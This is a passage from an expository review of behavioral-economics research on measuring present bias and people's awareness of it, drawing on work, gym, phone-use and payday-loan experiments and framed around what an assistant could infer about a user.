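When a person chooses among three or more foods with no natural order, some subtler patterns can also contradict consistency, but only if some food is never their favorite. In the statistical model that Sadoff and colleagues used, every food is sometimes the favorite, so their rejection of consistent preferences depended on what they assumed about taste shocks.

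Mistaken forecasts can also make people revise their plans. Someone who always underestimates how tired they will be on Wednesday will plan too much work and then cut it back, even if their β is 1. Strack and Taubinsky conclude that revision experiments can't identify this kind of optimism either.

### One set of choices, many values of β

To show how much this affects estimates, Strack and Taubinsky built a data set that roughly resembles the results of the work experiment. A person plans to do half the work in the earlier week. When the day comes, they do 45 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Taste shocks make the work more or less burdensome in each week. The analyst knows exactly how the burden grows with the amount of work, but not when the person learns about the shocks. Every value of β listed below fits the data perfectly.

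| What the person learns on the day | β if the burden grows with the square of the work | β if it grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| How hard each week is, the two being unrelated | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard next week is, having known about this week in advance | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard this week is, but nothing new about next week | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard both weeks are, next week being like this one plus a new shock | 0.93 | 1.11 |
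| How hard this week is, with the shock carrying over to next week at half strength | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| How hard this week is, with the shock carrying over at one and a half times its strength | 1.53 | 8.17 |

The estimates differ because, in this example, a few very hard weeks pull the average burden above that of a typical week. The person plans for the average. If they later learn how hard the current week is, it is usually easier than average, so a consistent person would usually do more than they had planned. Someone who does less must have a strong bias. If they instead learn how hard next week will be, it will usually be easier than they had planned for. This gives even a consistent person a reason to put work off, so the analyst can explain the delay by assuming little or no bias.

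The β of 0.15 comes from an ordinary assumption, that a bad week is followed by a somewhat bad one. This is arguably more realistic than the top row's assumption that the two weeks are unrelated. The β of 8.17 is implausible, and it comes from the odd assumption that a bad week signals an even worse one. Researchers have generally used an equation that corresponds to the top row. Strack and Taubinsky point out that its estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on β.

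They then returned to the actual data from the work experiment and assumed only that shocks multiply the burden of work. Even after they dropped the most extreme 20 percent of the individual estimates, any β from 0.66 to 1.12 remained possible. That range includes a substantial present bias, no bias and a mild bias toward the future.

### Putting a price on the options

Strack and Taubinsky propose measuring the options against something whose value doesn't change between the two dates. The experimenter could ask a person, both in advance and on the day, how much money they would pay at a fixed later date to get the snack they prefer. Their appetite when asked shouldn't affect what a few dollars will be worth to them at that later date. If it doesn't, the price a consistent person names in advance must equal the average of the prices they name on the day.

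This separates the two snack eaters who made identical choices. If a dollar at the later date is worth 1 to each of them, before any discounting, they would name these prices:

| | Consistent | Present-biased (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | $0.20 for the healthy snack | $1.60 for the healthy snack |
| On 80 percent of days | $1 for the unhealthy snack | $2 for the unhealthy snack |
| On 20 percent of days | $5 for the healthy snack | $4 for the healthy snack |
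| Average on the day | $0.20 for the healthy snack | $0.80 for the unhealthy snack |

The prices show how strongly the person feels on each kind of day, which the choices do not. For work, they can even give an exact value of β, because the person feels the whole burden on the day they do it. Suppose a user would do an hour of tedious work next week for $4, payable a month later. On the day, they ask for $3 if it is an easy day and $7 if it is a hard one, and easy and hard days are equally common. Their average price on the day is $5, so β is 4/5. The analyst doesn't need to know when the user learned about the shocks, because the shocks average out. Augenblick and Rabin used this approach in a later experiment on tedious work.

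The method fails if the value of the later payment changes as well. A user who loses their job between the two dates will want more money for reasons unrelated to the work. Strack and Taubinsky consider the method least risky when the two choices are close together and the payment is small and far in the future. The payment need not be money, and users could instead choose twice, a week apart, between work now and work in a year's time. They are unlikely to learn anything during that week that changes how they feel about next year's work.

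A user who underestimates next week's work will name too low a price for it in advance, which makes β look lower than it is. An assistant would therefore have to check whether the user's forecasts are accurate. It would also need prices from enough days to average out good and bad days, which would be easier to get for a weekly chore than for an annual tax return.

### What a revision reveals about one person

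Revisions are least informative about individuals, but an assistant needs to know about its own user. If people revised their plans mainly because of a stable present bias, those who revised most on one occasion should also revise most on the next. In the grocery experiment, the correlation between customers' exchanges on different occasions was 0.2 to 0.33. Squaring these figures, Strack and Taubinsky conclude that stable differences between people explain only 4 to 11 percent of the variation in revisions.

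The work experiment offers an even clearer test because participants went through the procedure twice. Strack and Taubinsky compared each person's β in the two rounds and found a correlation of −0.08, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.15. Even at the top of that interval, stable differences would explain only about 2 percent of the variation. They argue that careless answers don't explain the low correlation, because participants' advance and later allocations in the same round were closely related. That argument isn't conclusive, because the gap between two similar allocations can be mostly noise even if each allocation is fairly reliable.

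A low correlation also doesn't show that people are unbiased. If everyone had a β of 0.89, each person's revisions would vary only because of shocks and noise, and the correlation would be zero. But an assistant that assigned its user a low β after seeing one sharp cutback would have little reason to expect another the next time.

There is still some evidence that revisions are related to present bias. Giné and colleagues found such a link in Malawi, and little sign that shocks to the household, such as an unexpected expense, caused the revisions, though a survey may miss the small, everyday changes in wants that matter in the snack example. In the work experiment, participants whose revisions indicated present bias were more likely to accept a free offer that made their advance choices more likely to count. Among the grocery customers, by contrast, 44 percent of those who had exchanged items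 gave up the option of doing so again, compared with 60 percent of the others. Present-biased people unaware of their bias would behave this way, but so would consistent people who value the freedom to respond to how they feel.

In most studies, people revise their choices toward whatever is more immediately gratifying, and Strack and Taubinsky themselves doubt that this is a coincidence. Explaining it without present bias requires assuming that the rare, strong preferences almost always favor the more virtuous option, whether people are choosing food, work or films. Present bias is therefore probably common, but this evidence doesn't show how strong it is or which users have it.

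### Choices that might not count

The random draw that gives people a reason to answer honestly may also weaken the bias being measured. A reward is probably less tempting when people have only a 10 percent chance of getting it. In a 1995 study with hypothetical money, 82 percent of people preferred $50 immediately to $55 in four weeks, but only 39 percent did when each payment had a 50 percent chance of arriving.

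Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested this with real work. Online workers in the United States and Canada split a batch of 360 short counting tasks between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. Reddinger varied how likely it was that a choice made on the first Wednesday would take effect:

| Chance that the choice counts | Estimated β | Standard error |
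|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| 20 percent | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| 50 percent | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| Certain | 0.281 | 0.190 |

The estimate at 10 percent is almost the same as in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment. When the choice was certain to count, many more workers chose on the day to put off nearly all of the work than had planned to.

Because Reddinger assigned workers to the four groups at random, taste shocks can't easily explain the differences between them. The estimate of 0.281 is much less reliable. Its standard error is 0.19, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.65. It also rests on only two choices per worker, so Reddinger had to take the growth of the burden from the group with a 10 percent chance. It isn't clear that certainty is what matters, because the estimates for a certain choice and a 50 percent chance are statistically indistinguishable. Workers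 in both these groups knew which exchange rate would apply, whereas workers in the other groups had to consider five possible rates. Perhaps people think harder about a choice that is likely to count, and otherwise repeat what they said on Monday.

A user's real choices nearly always have consequences, so an assistant that measured present bias by asking what the user would do in imaginary situations might find much less of it than the user shows in everyday life.

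Two meta-analyses cover many such experiments. As Reddinger reports, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) reviewed 28 studies in which people divided money or work between dates. They found no present bias for money. For work, they estimated an average β between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on how they corrected for selective publication. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) included other methods and found an average of 0.82 for work. The twelve studies of work they reviewed include Reddinger's, whose two very low estimates may explain part of the difference.

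These averages are more precise than any single experiment's estimate, but they depend on the same assumptions. If most of the studies used the equation that treats the burdens of the two weeks as unrelated, and gave each choice a small chance of counting, their agreement on a β of around 0.9 doesn't show whether either practice is sound.

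## Measuring whether people foresee their own bias

Even with a reliable estimate of a user's β, an assistant would not know how the user will respond to an offer of help. Suppose β is 0.5 and the assistant offers to lock a food-delivery app after ten in the evening. A sophisticated user may be glad of the lock because they expect to order food at eleven. A naive user doesn't expect to order, so they see no need for it. Warning a naive user that they order in most Thursdays may change their plans, while a sophisticated user has already allowed for the habit.

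These reactions depend on β̂, the present bias that people expect of their future selves, but neither choice in a revision experiment depends on it. A refusal doesn't reveal β̂ either, since a user with no bias would also, rightly, turn down the lock. Economists have mainly tried to measure β̂ by asking people to predict their own choices and checking the predictions, or by offering people a way to restrict their future choices and seeing who accepts.

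### Checking predictions against choices

Suppose an assistant offers its user tedious work at 10 cents a task, payable in a month. The user chooses to do 40 tasks on a day next week and predicts that they will choose 38 when they choose again that day. When the day comes, they choose 34.

To turn these numbers into β and β̂, the assistant needs to know how the user responds to wages. Suppose that, for work next week, they would do 38 tasks at 9.5 cents and 34 at 8.5 cents. On the day, they therefore behave as if the wage were 15 percent lower, because the effort is immediate and the pay is not. So β is 0.85. They expected to behave as if it were 5 percent lower, so β̂ is 0.95. The share of the bias they foresee is (1 − β̂)/(1 − β) = 0.05/0.15, or a third.

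*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) applied this method to 100 people over seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave a β of 0.83. According to the estimates, they understood at most 24 percent of their bias, which puts β̂ at 0.96 or above, close to full naivete.

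A wrong prediction, like a revised plan, may only mean that the user underestimated how dull the work would be. Practice beforehand makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because people's view of a task also depends on how they feel when asked. Augenblick and Rabin found that participants wanted to do 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks if they had just finished a batch than if they were about to start one. An assistant that asks rested users for forecasts will therefore tend to find them overconfident.

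People seem to predict other people's delays more accurately than their own. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, surveyed 57 accounting students who had to pick a company to analyze and email their choice to the instructor within about two months. No two students could have the same company, so those who emailed earlier had more to choose from. On average, students predicted that they would send the email 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would send theirs 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days before. Among the students who made both predictions, 58 percent expected to be earlier than their classmates and 12 percent expected to be later.

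The survey was anonymous and paid nothing for accuracy, so some students may have reported what they intended to do rather than what they expected to do. Fedyk therefore ran a four-week laboratory experiment with paid work. Participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of work when they had to start at once than when they chose ahead of time. They predicted almost none of this drop for themselves, but predicted that the others would cut back by about 1.4 rounds. Later estimates from this work put β between 0.82 and 0.86, participants' belief about their own β (β̂) slightly above 1, and their belief about other people's β at 0.87.

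To get a good forecast of when a user will finish a report, an assistant should ask when a typical colleague would finish it. But the answer is little evidence of β̂, which concerns only what the user expects of themselves and determines whether they will accept help.

### Awareness about effort and awareness about money

The calculation with 40, 38 and 34 tasks assumes that the same β applies to effort and money. But experiments tend to find present bias for work and hardly any for payments, and this difference matters more for β̂ than for β.

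Suppose the user has a β of 0.85 for effort and 1 for money. When they choose how much work to do next week, they discount the effort but not the pay, so they take on more than they would choose on the day, when they discount neither. Comparing the two choices still gives a β of 0.85. But if they are asked in advance what they will choose on the day, they will predict correctly even if they have no idea that they are biased about effort, because they will discount neither effort nor pay in that choice. An analyst who assumes a single β would mistake the correct prediction for evidence of self-knowledge. A prediction does reveal β̂ for effort if it is about a choice their future self will make for a still later date, because that self will discount the effort and a naive user won't expect it.

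A three-day online experiment, run in 2021 and 2022, used this idea. Participants chose how much transcription work to do on each day at various piece rates, and predicted some of their later choices. The researchers paid everyone on the evening of the third day, so money was a future reward on the first two days and a more or less immediate one on the third. This difference let them estimate the two kinds of bias separately. Of 138 recruits, 115 completed the study. The main analysis covers 80, after the researchers dropped people with missing, unvarying or especially erratic answers.

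| Assumption | β, effort | β̂, effort | β, money | β̂, money | Share of effort bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same values for effort and money | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 90% |
| Separate values | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 67% |
| Separate values, δ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 57% |

Assuming a single value for both money and effort makes people look much more self-aware than estimating separate values does. The model with separate values fits the data significantly better, and none of its estimates for money differs reliably from 1.

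The shares in the last column are rough. In the versions with separate values, the researchers couldn't rule out that β̂ for effort equaled β, or that it equaled 1, so the data are compatible with full awareness of the bias and with none. The shares are also well above the 24 percent ceiling from the seven-week experiment, perhaps because people find it easier to predict what they will do tomorrow than next week. An assistant often has to ask about next week.

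Individual results were more encouraging, with 59 of 77 participants correctly anticipating the direction of their bias in the effort estimates, including some who were biased toward the future. But people who were aware of their bias about effort were only slightly more likely to be aware of one about money, with a correlation of 0.30. A user who knows that they put off chores may therefore not foresee their own bias about money.

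### When a reward for accuracy changes the behavior

People may predict their own behavior carelessly if nothing depends on their answers. Paying them for accuracy solves that problem, but they can then change their behavior to match their predictions.

The gym user with a β of 0.5 stays home when a workout takes an effort of 6 and brings a later benefit of 10. Suppose the assistant promises a bonus worth 3, paid later, for a correct prediction. If the user has predicted that they will go, going is worth −6 + 0.5 × 13 = 0.5, so they go. A sophisticated user predicts a visit because they know the bonus will then get them to go, while a naive user predicts one because they expect to go anyway, though without the bonus they would stay home. In both cases the assistant observes an accurate forecast and a workout, with no sign of present bias.

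With a bonus of 1, the prediction no longer changes the outcome. Both users stay home, although the naive user predicted a visit and the sophisticated user predicted none. The experimenter therefore wants a reward large enough that people think about their predictions, but too small to change whether they visit.

Fedyk paid half of the participants between 10 and 40 cents for a correct prediction and the other half nothing, and the results were much the same. This suggests that the payments didn't lead people to use their predictions as commitments. The paper also argues that naive people wouldn't use a prediction that way, but this is weaker evidence because it assumes the naivete that the predictions were supposed to measure. In the three-day experiment, participants could earn 20 pence if one randomly chosen prediction was within two jobs of the number they completed, and 87 percent of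 predictions were close enough. But present bias changed people's choices by only about half a job on average, so someone wholly unaware of it would usually have earned the bonus too.

Outside the laboratory, the largest safe bonus may be even smaller. When the effort of a workout varies, the user will be almost indifferent about exercising on some days, and even a small bonus can then change the decision.

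### Why signing up looked like proof

Many economists have preferred to test whether people foresee their bias by observing what they will give up. In a strict commitment contract, a person agrees to lose an option or pay a penalty, and gets nothing in return except influence over their own later behavior. A time-consistent person has no use for such a contract, and neither does a fully naive one, who expects to behave well anyway. It seems to follow that anyone who signs knows about their bias.

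*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) lists 33 studies that offered people commitment contracts, in areas from saving to drinking. On average, 37 percent of people accepted a penalty and 45 percent accepted a restriction on their options. The average for penalties was 47 percent when the researchers supplied the money at stake and 22 percent when people risked their own. Only 17 of the studies mentioned that people might have signed for reasons other than foreseeing their own bias.

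The work, grocery and bed-net studies gave conflicting answers on whether people with present bias favor commitment, so there was already reason to doubt that choosing commitment shows people foresee their bias. *Conquering the inner couch potato*, a laboratory study of tasks that required effort or waiting, suggests that people may commit for another reason. Its participants often bound themselves in advance, but a model in which they did so to increase their motivation for the more rewarding option fit their choices better than one in which they were guarding against a failure of willpower.

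Signing doesn't show that someone understands their bias well, either. In *When Commitment Fails*, John gives a theoretical reason why a little naivete can be worse than none. Suppose the gym user has a β of 0.5 but thinks it is 0.55. They expect to stay home, since −6 + 0.55 × 10 = −0.5, and look for the smallest penalty that would prevent it. They calculate that a penalty of 1 is enough, because 0.55 × 11 is just above 6. On the day, going is worth −6 + 0.5 × 11 = −0.5, so they stay home and pay the penalty. A fully sophisticated user would have chosen a penalty slightly above 2 and gone. Both users would sign up if an assistant let them set their own penalties.

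### The value of staying free to decide

Refusals are just as ambiguous, because a binding contract also applies on days when the user has good reason to break it.

Suppose the effort of a workout is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 12, and the benefit is still 10. The user ought to stay home when the effort is above 10, but a user with a β̂ of 0.5 expects to stay home whenever it is above 5. This user would sign a contract that forces them to go every day, because the worthwhile workouts they would otherwise expect to skip, with an effort between 5 and 10, outweigh the pointless ones they would have to do, with an effort between 10 and 12.

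Someone with a β̂ of 0.85 expects to skip worthwhile workouts only when the effort is between 8.5 and 10, for an average loss of 0.09 a day. The contract would prevent that loss but force workouts that aren't worthwhile when the effort is between 10 and 12, for an average loss of 0.17 a day, so this user refuses it. In this example, nobody with a β̂ above 0.8 wants to be bound, even though workouts are worth the effort five days out of six. Carrera and colleagues proved more generally that the β-δ model often predicts no demand for commitment at all when there is a moderate chance of costs exceeding benefits.

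Self-knowledge can even make a contract less attractive. Suppose the effort ranges from 0 to 20 and the contract charges the user 2 each time they stay home. Judged in advance, the contract makes a time-consistent user worse off by 0.90 a day, a user with a β̂ of 0.8 worse off by 0.94, and one with a β̂ of 0.5 worse off by 1.18. The last user expects the penalty to raise their attendance from 25 to 30 percent of days, and expects to pay it on the other 70 percent. If users like these sign anyway, out of confusion or politeness, teaching them about their bias should make them sign less often.

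A wish for flexibility is weak evidence about bias. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, put prices on binding oneself in advance and on staying free to decide, to find out why people who say they value privacy give their data away for little. Participants preferred flexibility, and Cofone concludes that they are uncertain about what companies will do with their data and are not giving in to temptation. The uncertainty is plausible, but a naive person with strong present bias would also choose to stay free, because they don't expect to misuse the freedom. The preference is evidence against participants being tempted and knowing it, but they could still be tempted without knowing it.

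### Contracts to go more and contracts to go less

To find out who signs and why, Carrera and colleagues recruited 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. In a separate question, they chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited 11 times or fewer. Members in the first two of the study's three waves also answered both questions for thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

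| Threshold | Chose the contract for more visits | Chose the contract for fewer visits | Chose "fewer" among those who chose "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

At the 12-visit threshold, about a fifth of all members chose both contracts. A few people might want to exercise less, but no self-control problem would give someone a reason to choose both contracts at the same threshold. People who chose one were also more likely than others to choose the other, as one would expect if people differ in how much they misjudge unfamiliar offers or like to say yes.

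The members weren't simply misreading the question. Those who expected frequent visits thought they were more likely to meet the "more" target and less likely to meet the "fewer" target, even if they had chosen both contracts. Leaving out members who failed an attention or comprehension check lowered the share choosing "fewer" contracts by only a percentage point. Most choices of "fewer" also can't be explained by members who would have stayed under the limit anyway, since people who expected to exceed it by several visits were nearly as likely to choose it.

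Random errors don't cancel out in yes-or-no choices. If 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, 14 percent will sign, and most of them won't want it.

The researchers also tested whether self-knowledge increases demand for the contracts. In the first wave, they showed a random half of members a graph of their own visits over the past 20 weeks. This did not change members' forecasts. In later waves, they also asked members to work out their weekly average from the graph and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Members who received this version lowered their forecasts, and the share who wanted "more" contracts fell by 8 percentage points from about half. Users may therefore be less willing to accept a penalty after an assistant effectively warns them about their bias.

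The contracts did increase gym attendance. In the third wave, the researchers randomly assigned members the 12-visit contract, regardless of whether they had wanted it. It raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who hadn't. But 35 percent of those who had wanted it missed the target and lost the $80. By the long-run criterion, Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose this contract were $18.69 worse off on average. A subsidy of $1.90 per visit, offered to everyone, would have raised average attendance by as much with a larger net benefit to society, partly because it rewards every visit equally, while the contract leads people to put off going and then cram visits in at the end.

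This evidence comes from one gym with unusually well-educated members and one kind of contract, in which people risked money they had only just been offered. People may think harder about a penalty that comes out of their savings. Still, when a user accepts a restriction, an assistant may mistake a tendency to accept suggestions for self-knowledge.

### What people would pay for an incentive

Carrera and colleagues propose a measure of β̂ that is less distorted by random errors. It takes an incentive that people would want anyway and measures how much more they value it than the money they expect to earn from it.

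Suppose a user expects to visit the gym 8 times in a month if someone pays them $2 a visit, and 9 times at $3. If they expect no bias, the raise should be worth about $8.50 to them. They gain a dollar on each of the 8 visits they would have made anyway, and about half a dollar on the ninth, which was worth making only once the pay had risen part of the way from $2 to $3. If they would give up $10.50 for the raise, the extra $2 is what they would pay to have their future self go once more. Carrera and colleagues call this the behavior change premium. For a raise of $1, it equals

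(1 − β̂) × (b + p + 0.5) × the expected number of extra visits

where b is the later benefit of a visit in dollars and p is the pay before the raise. The user expects their future self to go only when the effort is below β̂ times the later rewards. A visit that the raise only just brings about is therefore worth the remaining share of those rewards, 1 − β̂, to the person planning it. If b is $10, then 2 = (1 − β̂) × 12.5, and β̂ is 0.84.

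A premium above zero shows that people expect some bias, whatever b is, as long as they don't just enjoy being offered incentives. To allow for that possibility, the researchers excluded the first dollar of the incentive. Members would pay $18.30 for that dollar, though they expected to make only about 13 visits. Over the remaining range, members were willing to pay $1.78 for each extra future visit. The more thorough information treatment raised the premium but lowered demand for contracts. Errors in a price can go in either direction, so they tend to cancel out in an average.

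Members also predicted their attendance, and the researchers paid a random selection of them different amounts per visit to see how often they would really go. Without payment, members expected 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. With $7 a visit, they expected 17.7 and made 13.3. The researchers combined these figures with the premium:

| Group | β | β̂ | Share of bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
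| All members | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| No information | 0.54 | 0.86 | 30% |
| More thorough information | 0.54 | 0.78 | 49% |
| Chose the 12-visit contract | 0.50 | 0.81 | 37% |

People who chose the contract hardly differ from those who did not. The information changed β̂ but not β, which supports the model. If members had overestimated their attendance only because they forgot about colds and late meetings, correcting the forecast should not have increased the value they placed on changing their own behavior.

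The exact values of β and β̂ depend on b, the later benefit of a visit, which the researchers put at $9.66. In principle, a fee of b per visit would cancel this benefit, leaving nothing for present bias to discount, so forecast and actual attendance would be equal. The experiment didn't charge such a fee, so the researchers had to extend the two attendance curves to the point where they meet. Between $0 and $7, the range the experiment covered, the curves barely approach each other, with forecasts rising by 6.2 visits and actual attendance by 6.1. The meeting point depends on the assumed distribution of effort. A second distribution gave similar values, 0.51 for β and 0.82 for β̂, but different assumptions about the lowest possible effort changed the estimates and fitted the data less well.

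For a single user, the premium is much less informative. About a third of the individual measurements were negative, which taken literally would mean that people often wanted to exercise less, and the same person's premiums at different pay levels had a correlation of only 0.17. An assistant that asked its user to price a few incentives would mostly measure how well they handle the question. Forecasts are easier to collect, and the assistant can check one every week. But repeated forecasts show only that the user expects to do better than they do. To learn whether the user thinks they have a bias, or would want help with it, the assistant would also have to ask each time how often they would like to go.

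## Field estimates from phones, loans, gyms and health work

Gym members reveal how often they expect to go when they choose how to pay. A flat fee of $70 a month is cheaper than a pass at $10 a visit only for someone who goes more than seven times a month. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 per expected visit, and on average would have saved $600 over their membership by buying ten-visit passes at $10 a visit.

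These members seem naive, but a sophisticated member might pay just as much. With a pass, each workout uses up $10 worth of visits, which may discourage members from going. With a flat fee, an extra workout costs nothing, so someone who foresees their own reluctance could reasonably pay more for that plan. To tell naive members from sophisticated ones, an analyst needs to know how often they expected to go.

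Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, collected such forecasts from 111 students and staff at Berkeley who did not exercise regularly. They asked participants directly how often they would go to the gym in particular weeks. They also found how much money each participant considered as good as a coupon paying between $1 and $7 per visit. Predictions made early in the semester were 2.5 to 5.5 times actual attendance, and those made a month later were 2 to 4 times actual attendance.

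Part of this overconfidence probably had nothing to do with self-control. Both sets of predictions covered the same weeks, all at least a week away, so present bias can't explain why the predictions fell. Acland and Levy suggest that people at first underestimated how busy they would be.

Their experiment also raises habit as a rival explanation for some apparent present bias. They offered about half the participants $100 to go to the gym twice a week for a month. After the payments stopped, this group went 0.19 times a week more than the others, though most of the effect disappeared over the winter break. The group doesn't seem to have predicted this increase. Everyone lowered their forecasts over the month, but those who had been going regularly lowered theirs by less, perhaps because they had discovered that exercise was getting easier. The difference appeared only in forecasts for weeks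 without a coupon.

A user who refuses to start exercising may therefore have no present bias (β = 1) and not realize that the second month will be easier than the first. An assistant could help this user by explaining that, but a present-biased user might already know it and still put off the first visit to the gym.

Even good forecasts leave β undetermined. In *What Do We Know About Our Future Selves?*, Acland (2009) worked out what the same experiment can identify. Suppose people predict that with a $2 coupon they would go to the gym as often as they actually go with a $5 coupon. The $3 difference equals (β̂ − β) times the later benefit of a visit, which is the part of that benefit they expected to count but didn't. If the later benefit is worth $10, the gap between β̂ and β is 0.3, but if it is worth $30, the gap is only 0.1. A similar comparison gives the value of the habit, which Acland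 put at $0.40 to $0.50 a visit on average and $4.50 for the minority who clearly formed one.

### Phones, temptation and habit

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe an experiment they designed to measure habit and self-control separately. In the spring and summer of 2020, they tracked the phones of 1,933 American adults, recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day.

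A random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They learned of the bonus three weeks before it began. Separately, the researchers gave a random 60 percent a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't immediately override a limit.

While the bonus was on offer, people who could earn it used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39 percent. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the bonus ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction is evidence of habit, which does not require present bias.

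The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78 percent still had limits tight enough to affect their use in the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People with neither the bonus nor the tool used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted.

Allcott and colleagues estimated temptation in dollars instead of estimating β. They defined temptation as how much more an hour on the apps seems to be worth in the moment than in advance. The bonus lets them convert minutes into dollars. If $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes a day, then a reduction of one hour a day corresponds to $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, or about 0.4 of an hour, so temptation comes to $1.09 an hour. The 6 minutes that people failed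 to predict correspond to $0.27, so they foresaw about three quarters of their temptation.

Calculating β from temptation requires more information. If an hour on the apps has a later cost of h dollars, such as from lost sleep, a present-biased person ignores a share 1 − β of that cost in the moment, so temptation equals (1 − β)h. With temptation at $1.09 an hour, β would be 0.5 if h were $2.18 and 0.8 if h were $5.45. Whatever their β, a fee of $1.09 an hour would reduce participants' use to the level they would choose for themselves in advance. An assistant that helps someone limit their phone use could therefore work with the dollar figure alone, but it couldn't use that figure to infer anything about how the same person saves or exercises.

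Habit increases the effect of temptation on use. In the model, one extra minute a day over three weeks leads directly to 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and so on, for a total of 0.49. Those minutes also strengthen the habit, so a temptation that initially adds 24.3 minutes a day ends up adding 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes. Allcott and colleagues use this calculation to reach their main result, that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use.

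Allcott and colleagues observed the 16 percent directly but estimated the 31 percent with their model. The effect of the limits shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day by the last week, which counts against the 31 percent estimate because the effect should have grown if people with limits were gradually losing the habit. They suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

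The calculation of temptation also assumes that the limits removed all of it and had no other effect. If they removed only part of it, the true figure is higher, and alternative methods give estimates of about $1 to $3 an hour. But a limit set the day before may also stop someone who has a good reason to stay online, which would make the estimate too high. About half of the time people saved on these apps went to other apps on the phone.

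The small forecasting error may make people look more self-aware than they are. The researchers told participants their recent average use just before asking for a prediction, and use was fairly steady, so anyone who repeated that number would have been nearly right. Participants' demand for the limits and interest in the bonus are better evidence that they knew they had a problem. Twenty-four percent said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted an incentive to use their phones less.

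Participants also understood the habit better than the gym-goers did. They predicted that the bonus would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day and that some of the reduction would last. But they hardly acted on this knowledge. Someone who took the habit fully into account would have started cutting back before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier. The model predicts that such a person would cut 16 minutes a day, but participants cut 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period. So a user can give an assistant an accurate forecast of a habit and still ignore the habit when making decisions.

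A habit isn't necessarily a problem, either. In the model, removing habit while leaving temptation in place would reduce use by 75 minutes a day, but some of that habit may reflect things people are glad to have built up, such as contact with friends. An assistant that treated all persistent use as a failure of self-control would greatly overestimate the size of that failure.

The average also hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Asking people how much they want to restrict their use helps to tell them apart. In the original experiment, both treatments improved survey measures of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among participants who had expressed above-average interest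 in doing so.

These figures describe adults in 2020, before short videos became so popular. Allcott and colleagues also walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and expect that the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. In March 2026 an American court held Meta and Google liable in K.G.M. v. Meta for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That ruling may encourage people to treat heavy use as addiction, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that any particular user is addicted.

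### Borrowers who know they will borrow again

Payday loans are small loans that come due on the borrower's next payday. A typical one costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, which amounts to 391 percent a year, and most borrowers soon take out another. Critics often assume that borrowers don't expect to borrow again.

In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020), Allcott, Kim and colleagues tested the assumption with 1,205 customers of a large lender in Indiana. On average, borrowers thought they had a 70 percent chance of taking out another payday loan within eight weeks. In the group that received no incentive, 74 percent did. People who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chances by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were right on average.

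The researchers also surveyed 103 people with relevant expertise, including economists and regulators. On average, these experts guessed that borrowers would put the chance at 40 percent. A designer who relied on them would have built an assistant that warned borrowers about something most of them already knew.

An accurate forecast doesn't show whether people want to behave differently, so Allcott and colleagues offered borrowers $100 for staying free of payday loans for eight weeks. They also asked what guaranteed payment the borrowers would value equally. Both payments would arrive about 12 weeks later, so present bias on the day of the survey didn't affect the comparison.

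Borrowers expected the $100 reward to lower their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. Someone with no bias would value it at about $40. They would collect the full $100 in the 30 percent of cases in which they wouldn't have borrowed anyway, which is worth $30. In another 20 percent of cases they would give up a loan they wanted, so they would gain only about half of the $100 on average, which adds $10. Borrowers valued the reward at $52, which means they would pay $12 to have their future selves borrow less.

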